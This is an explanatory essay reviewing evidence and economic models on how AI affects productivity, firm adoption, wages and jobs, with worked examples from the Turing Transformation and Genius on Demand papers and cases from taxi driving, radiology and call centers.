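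AI's abilities have also grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Todd himself predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

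AI might also do some of the reorganizing. The tightly linked retailer needed messages between managers because two people made separate decisions. A single AI system that both recommended products and ordered stock could earn the full 6 without those messages. Unlike electric motors, AI models can also help redesign the workplace by writing software, drafting new procedures and coordinating work between departments. If they do this well, the cost of reorganizing falls along with the cost of prediction, and the electricity analogy becomes a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

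Todd's evidence is strongest on what AI can do and how much customers pay for it. Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that this gap between what AI can do and its effect on the economy will persist. They consider AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast the technology improves. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's argument about systems is closer to the view of Kapoor and colleagues, but it holds only if firms still need people to carry out the changes.

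### How far AI has spread

Surveys of firms show adoption rising quickly from a low base. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses with employees whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any part of the business. The share reporting such use rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

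The wording changed again when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share on the new question was 25.0% at the start of November. By October, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with 23% of those with fewer than five.

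Other sources give higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) found that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, but its data come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are not a random sample of American firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of their firms used AI.

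Even the lower Census figures show much faster adoption than the electricity comparison suggests. If the share of American businesses using AI keeps rising at the past year's pace, it will reach half by about the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. But Devine's figures measure electricity's share of the power driving machinery, while the Census survey counts a business as an AI user even if it used AI only once in two weeks. Todd's figure of 5.7% of work tasks is more comparable, and it is still small. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues regularly used AI themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

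There is much less evidence that firms have redesigned themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The best-documented gains come from point solutions, which improve existing jobs. In the studies that Fruits and Stout review, customer support workers with an AI tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. Accountants who used AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and moved about 9% of their working hours from routine data entry to tasks such as talking to clients. The support workers' gain counts against the strongest version of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's claim, that firms get little from AI until they reorganize.

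Redesign may come from new firms, which have no old structure to replace. Fruits and Stout describe research that found more first-time founders starting businesses after ChatGPT's release, with smaller founding teams. This could be an early sign of companies built around AI, although a company with a small founding team may not work in a new way or take business from older ones.

The effect on national productivity is also hard to see. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that building data centers has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%. Both figures come from a simulation of extra spending, so they don't measure whether AI makes firms more productive. Furman thinks the signs of a productivity gain are "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues likewise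 conclude that the recent rise in American productivity growth comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI.

Others are more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported a Stanford expert's view that the economy was entering a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. This view draws on the productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money on training and new procedures that produce little measurable output, so productivity stagnates or falls before it rises. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give a similar account of electricity.

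Fruits and Stout note that weak productivity figures can't distinguish between two explanations. Firms may still be adjusting, or AI's effects may be small even after it has spread. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, by less than 0.66% over ten years.

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The executives also gave a forecast that can be checked. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

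## Whether automating tasks hurts workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks AI developers are too keen to build machines that do what people already do. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human, and Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers have pursued human-like AI ever since. If a machine can replace workers, they lose the power to bargain for a share of what a firm produces, and more of the income goes to the machine's owners.

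Brynjolfsson's argument is partly about who owns knowledge. An employer can't take an experienced worker's knowledge and sell it, so the worker can charge for using it. Once software holds the same knowledge, a company can own it and copy it. A government could tax the owners and share out the money, but people whose work was no longer needed would have little power to stop a later government from ending the payments. Brynjolfsson prefers augmentation, in which machines help people do new things. If engineers had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but none of the goods invented since.

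Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, has also called for steering AI towards tools that help workers. Schools, for example, could use AI to help teachers adapt lessons to each student rather than to automate grading.

In 2023 Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied in a *Science* article, *Do we want less automation?*, that automating some tasks can augment labor elsewhere. If a machine takes over a skill that few people have, many others may be able to do jobs that used to require it. They call this a "Turing Transformation" and model it formally in *The Turing Transformation*, a longer paper for the Brookings Institution.

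### When a scarce skill becomes common

The model adapts one of Acemoglu's. Making a product takes equal amounts of an expert task and an ordinary task. Each worker has two hours and could earn 0.3 an hour elsewhere, measured in units of the product. A skilled worker spends an hour on each task and makes one unit. Everyone can do the ordinary task, but unskilled workers are so slow at the expert one that no firm hires them. A skilled worker therefore earns at least 0.6, what two hours would earn elsewhere, and at most 1, the whole unit.

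Suppose an AI can do the expert task for 0.4 per unit. A worker can now spend both hours on the ordinary task, enough for two units, but splitting the work between a person and a machine wastes a quarter of the output. That leaves 1.5 units, of which 0.6 pays for the AI and up to 0.9 goes to the worker.

| | Without AI | With AI, three workers for each skilled one | With AI, skilled workers only |
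|---|---|---|---|
| Workers employed | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost of AI | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Most that workers can earn in total | 1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

If one in three workers is skilled, employment in the sector triples and total pay there rises from at most 1 to 2.7. The workers gain less than that increase because the two newcomers each gave up 0.6 elsewhere. Counting that income, the three workers' total rises from at most 2.2 to 2.7. Each newcomer gains 0.3, while the skilled worker can lose 0.1.

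Acemoglu assumed that every worker has the skill, so nobody is waiting to enter, and pay falls from at most 1 to 0.9. Adopting the AI would leave firms and workers less to share in total, so they would do better to keep the old method. But the threat of adoption can still lower wages. A firm that could hire at the outside rate of 0.6 would make 0.3 with the AI, so it has no reason to pay more than 0.7 to a worker who does both tasks.

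The optimistic result assumes that customers will buy 4.5 times as much at the same price. If the price and the cost of the AI both fell by a third, newcomers would earn 0.6, no more than they could elsewhere. Skilled workers who had been earning the full 1 would lose a third of their pay, even if they kept working in the old way.

Workers also benefit only if they keep some of the gains. A company with a monopoly on the AI could charge 0.6 per unit instead of 0.4, which would leave each newcomer with only the outside income. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) acknowledge in the NBER version of the paper that AI's owners might have enough market power to do this.

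Agrawal and colleagues also argue that augmentation can increase inequality. Computers and the internet gave people new abilities, but they most benefited educated workers who were already well paid, while many clerical and manufacturing workers lost out. AI might work differently. Agrawal and colleagues cite Michael Webb's finding that machine-learning patents often describe tasks such as detecting and classifying, which are common in high-wage jobs.

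### Taxi drivers, nurses and call centers

London's taxi drivers have had to pass a test of their knowledge of the city's streets since 1865, and most studied for three or four years. Digital maps made that skill available to anyone with a phone, and Uber combined the maps with a way to find passengers. Agrawal and colleagues count about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in the United States in 2018, and more than ten times as many people driving for Uber by 2023. These totals don't adjust for hours driven.

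The number of licensed taxi drivers in London fell from 22,409 in March 2020 to 16,919 in January 2025, according to the city's transport authority, TfL (2025). TaxiPoint's *Is there light at the end of the tunnel?* (2026) put the number at 15,938 in May 2026, almost 9,000 fewer than ten years earlier. The number of private hire drivers, who include Uber's, did not grow during the recent decline in taxi drivers. TaxiPoint reported 111,263 private hire drivers in July 2026, about as many as in March 2020.

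Uber's London drivers have not captured much of the gain either. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of their pay, found that their average hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation, had been roughly flat since 2016. Earnings fell in the year after Uber introduced less predictable "dynamic" fares in early 2023, although passengers paid more. Uber's median share of fares rose, and on some trips the company took as much as half. Uber disputes that such shares are typical over a whole week.

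Easier entry also came with lower relative pay in the United States. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the national average. The new drivers presumably preferred this work to their alternatives, so the technology helped them but hurt existing drivers. Self-driving taxis could take the job from both groups, because they also automate the driving itself.

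Medicine could follow the same pattern, with diagnosis as the expert task. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that nurses could take on more of doctors' work if an AI made the diagnoses. In 2021 the United States had 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons, with median pay above $200,000, and 3 million for registered nurses. The suggestion is an argument rather than a trial result, and it requires regulators and hospitals to let nurses use the AI this way.

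The call center evidence is stronger. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Because of gains like these, Agrawal and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI may reduce inequality before increasing it. But the study's main results are about productivity, which can rise without raising the agents' pay.

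### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". A year later an AI model beat radiologists on some tests of reading scans. Yet Garicano (2025) reports in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that radiologists' pay and the demand for radiologists have reached record highs.

Scans vary more in practice than in tests, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for the result. Brynjolfsson cites a list of 26 tasks that radiologists do besides reading images, including comforting patients and planning care with other doctors. As in Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, help with one task can make the worker's remaining tasks more valuable.

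Radiology doesn't fit the Turing Transformation either. Reading scans is a scarce and well-paid skill, so AI that reads them should have let people with less training do the job. But a specialist still has to sign off on each case, so those people still can't do the job, and radiologists have kept their wage premium.

### Pay and entry-level jobs

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) tested the more general idea that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes, studying more than 300 occupations from 1980 to 2018. According to MIT Sloan, they measured expertise by looking for specialized language in descriptions of each job's tasks. When simpler tasks disappeared, wages tended to rise and employment to fall. When expert tasks disappeared, wages tended to fall and more people entered the occupation.

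*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) illustrates the difference with two kinds of clerk. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% as their numbers fell by 32%, whereas inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% as their numbers rose by 175%. The growth in inventory clerks supports Agrawal and colleagues on access to jobs, but the newcomers enter an occupation that pays less than it used to.

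Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, use a simulation to estimate how these effects might add up. It draws on American career histories and language models' ratings of what AI can do to each task, and it lets workers change occupations and learn on the job. In their middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%. Nearly all of this reduction in inequality comes from AI making tasks easier for less skilled people, the mechanism that Agrawal and colleagues proposed.

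Those figures assume that everybody adopts AI. Less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, and when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adoption, the wage ratio falls by 15% and the average wage gain shrinks to 0.3%. Easier tasks also give workers less reason to build skills, which reduces growth. The simulation supports the idea that AI can narrow pay gaps, but the size of the gain depends heavily on who learns to use it.

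Young workers may already be finding it harder to start their careers. Garicano cites a 2025 analysis of payroll data by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that early-career employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI. This doesn't contradict the call center study, because studies of people who already have jobs leave out those whom firms never hire. An AI assistant can help new agents handle more problems even as their employer hires fewer of them.

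### Which workers firms automate

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They think only technologies that create new expert tasks, as computer networks did for electricians, are certain to do this. They consider "expertise-leveling" tools ambiguous because these help less expert workers at the expense of people who already have the skill. Even new tasks may not help the workers who most need them. After 1980, automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work went to professionals, technicians and managers.

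Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, objects that teachers also level expertise. Universal schooling reduced the premium for literacy, and nobody considers that bad for workers. This is a good reply to anyone who would protect every scarce skill. But people who learn to read keep the skill, whereas workers who depend on an AI model may lose their advantage if its owner raises the price. Brynjolfsson's point about who owns knowledge applies here.

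ITIF, a Washington think tank, makes a broader case for automation in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*. It cites government figures showing that about 66% of American workers who lost jobs they had held for at least three years had found new ones. Most of those back in full-time work earned at least as much as before. But the figures cover job losses of all kinds, and about a third of the workers had no new job when surveyed.

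Gans also thinks economists should identify a market failure before asking governments to favor some kinds of AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2026) describe a possible one in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Suppose a firm pays a worker $30 an hour, although similar workers earn and produce only $20 an hour elsewhere. If a machine can do the job for $25 an hour, the firm saves $5 an hour by using it. But this uses $25 of resources to free up labor worth $20. The extra $10 in the worker's wage was a cost to the firm but not to society, so the firm has too much reason to automate.

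Acemoglu and Restrepo use American data from 1980 to 2016. They attribute 52% of the growth in inequality between groups of workers to automation, and about a fifth of that 52% to the loss of such premiums. They estimate that this misdirected automation offset 60–90% of the productivity gains. In an MIT News article on the study, Dizikes (2026) notes that many of the workers who lost premiums had no college degree.

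Removing a wage premium can therefore reduce one kind of inequality and increase another. Wages became more equal within the groups that automation affected, as Agrawal and colleagues' model would suggest, but those groups fell further behind other workers. The data predate generative AI, which may affect better-paid workers more. But a firm that automates to cut high wages won't necessarily automate the scarce skills that keep other people out of good jobs.

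### "Genius on Demand"

*Genius on Demand* (2025), which came two years after the *Science* article, considers a more capable kind of AI. It takes up a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could provide a "country of geniuses in a data center". In the model, routine workers apply existing knowledge, like a paralegal following precedent or a medical resident making a standard diagnosis, while geniuses work out new answers. Both find a question harder the further it is from existing knowledge.

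Suppose there is one known answer, and questions lie up to 0.5 away from it. At a distance d, a routine worker's answer is worth 1 − d/q, so routine workers can't usefully answer questions beyond the distance q. A genius's answer is worth 1 − ηd², where a higher η means that new knowledge is harder to create. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that η is at least as high for AI as for human geniuses. If q is 0.4 and η is 1 for human geniuses and 2 for AI, the values are as follows.

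| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Before AI, a manager with few geniuses sends them questions at a distance of about 0.4, the point where routine workers stop being useful. Once AI geniuses are plentiful, human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their lead over AI is largest. Routine workers keep their old questions at first because the organization hasn't changed, but in the long run the manager gives those questions to AI too.

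AI displaces routine workers completely if its η is no higher than 1/q², which is 6.25 here. Because q is assumed to be below 0.5, this limit is always above 4, and an AI with an η of 4 or less at least breaks even on every question. Complete displacement is therefore the normal result in the model for any AI that is useful across the whole field. But the model includes no wages or computing prices. It identifies who gives the best answer, and a firm might prefer a cheaper one. It also leaves out displaced workers' moves into other jobs.

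This is much less optimistic than the 2023 paper, but the two models don't contradict each other. In the 2023 model, AI does the expert task and a person still does the ordinary one, whereas in *Genius on Demand* AI answers the whole question, which leaves no ordinary task for newcomers. The hope in 2023 was that AI would help ordinary workers by making rare skills common, but in the 2025 model the people with the rarest skills keep their work and the others lose it. Agrawal and colleagues caution that treating AI as an independent worker may miss its greatest potential, as a tool that people use.

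Garicano, commenting on the paper, explains when each outcome is likely. If computing power is scarce, people remain valuable because their work saves computing power. If it is plentiful but every job still needs a person, as in radiology, income goes to workers and their wages become more equal. The 2023 paper describes a situation close to this one. People who know less than the AI become redundant only if computing power is plentiful and AI can work alone. In that case, most income goes to whoever controls the limited supply of problems worth solving.

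Even then, firms might create enough new problems to keep computing scarce. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of those it attempts, so an attempt is worth $80. Turning a vague need into a task that AI can attempt, with the right data and a way to check the answer, costs $50. Firms will keep creating tasks until the computing for each attempt costs $30, and people whose work saves computing will still earn wages. If preparing a task costs $90, firms stop creating new tasks and less skilled workers lose out. Garicano assumes this cost stays fixed. If AI can eventually prepare and check tasks cheaply, more tasks become worthwhile, but AI also takes over some of the work that people might have done.

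### The mathematics results of 2026

Human geniuses keep the furthest questions only because *Genius on Demand* assumes that AI is no more efficient than they are. If AI's η were 0.5 and theirs were still 1, AI would outperform them at every distance in the table, and its advantage would be largest at the furthest. With an unlimited supply of AI, the manager would then have no reason to use human geniuses.

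In 2026 AI solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Their proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A month earlier, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) described how a Claude model, with no human input, had found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. OpenAI published its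 own computer-checked refutation the same month, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

These results make it hard to assume that AI is the weaker genius, at least in mathematics. They don't settle the question for every field, because distance in the model isn't the same as difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis was very hard, but it was precisely stated and surrounded by more than a century of related work, and a computer could check the proof. A question about how to organize a new industry may be further from existing knowledge, and a computer may not be able to check the answer.

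The model also assumes the questions have already been chosen. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis early on, and people had chosen the problem long before. Choosing which questions are worth answering may remain valuable human work after AI becomes better at answering them, but *Genius on Demand* leaves that work out, so it can't show how many people the work would require.
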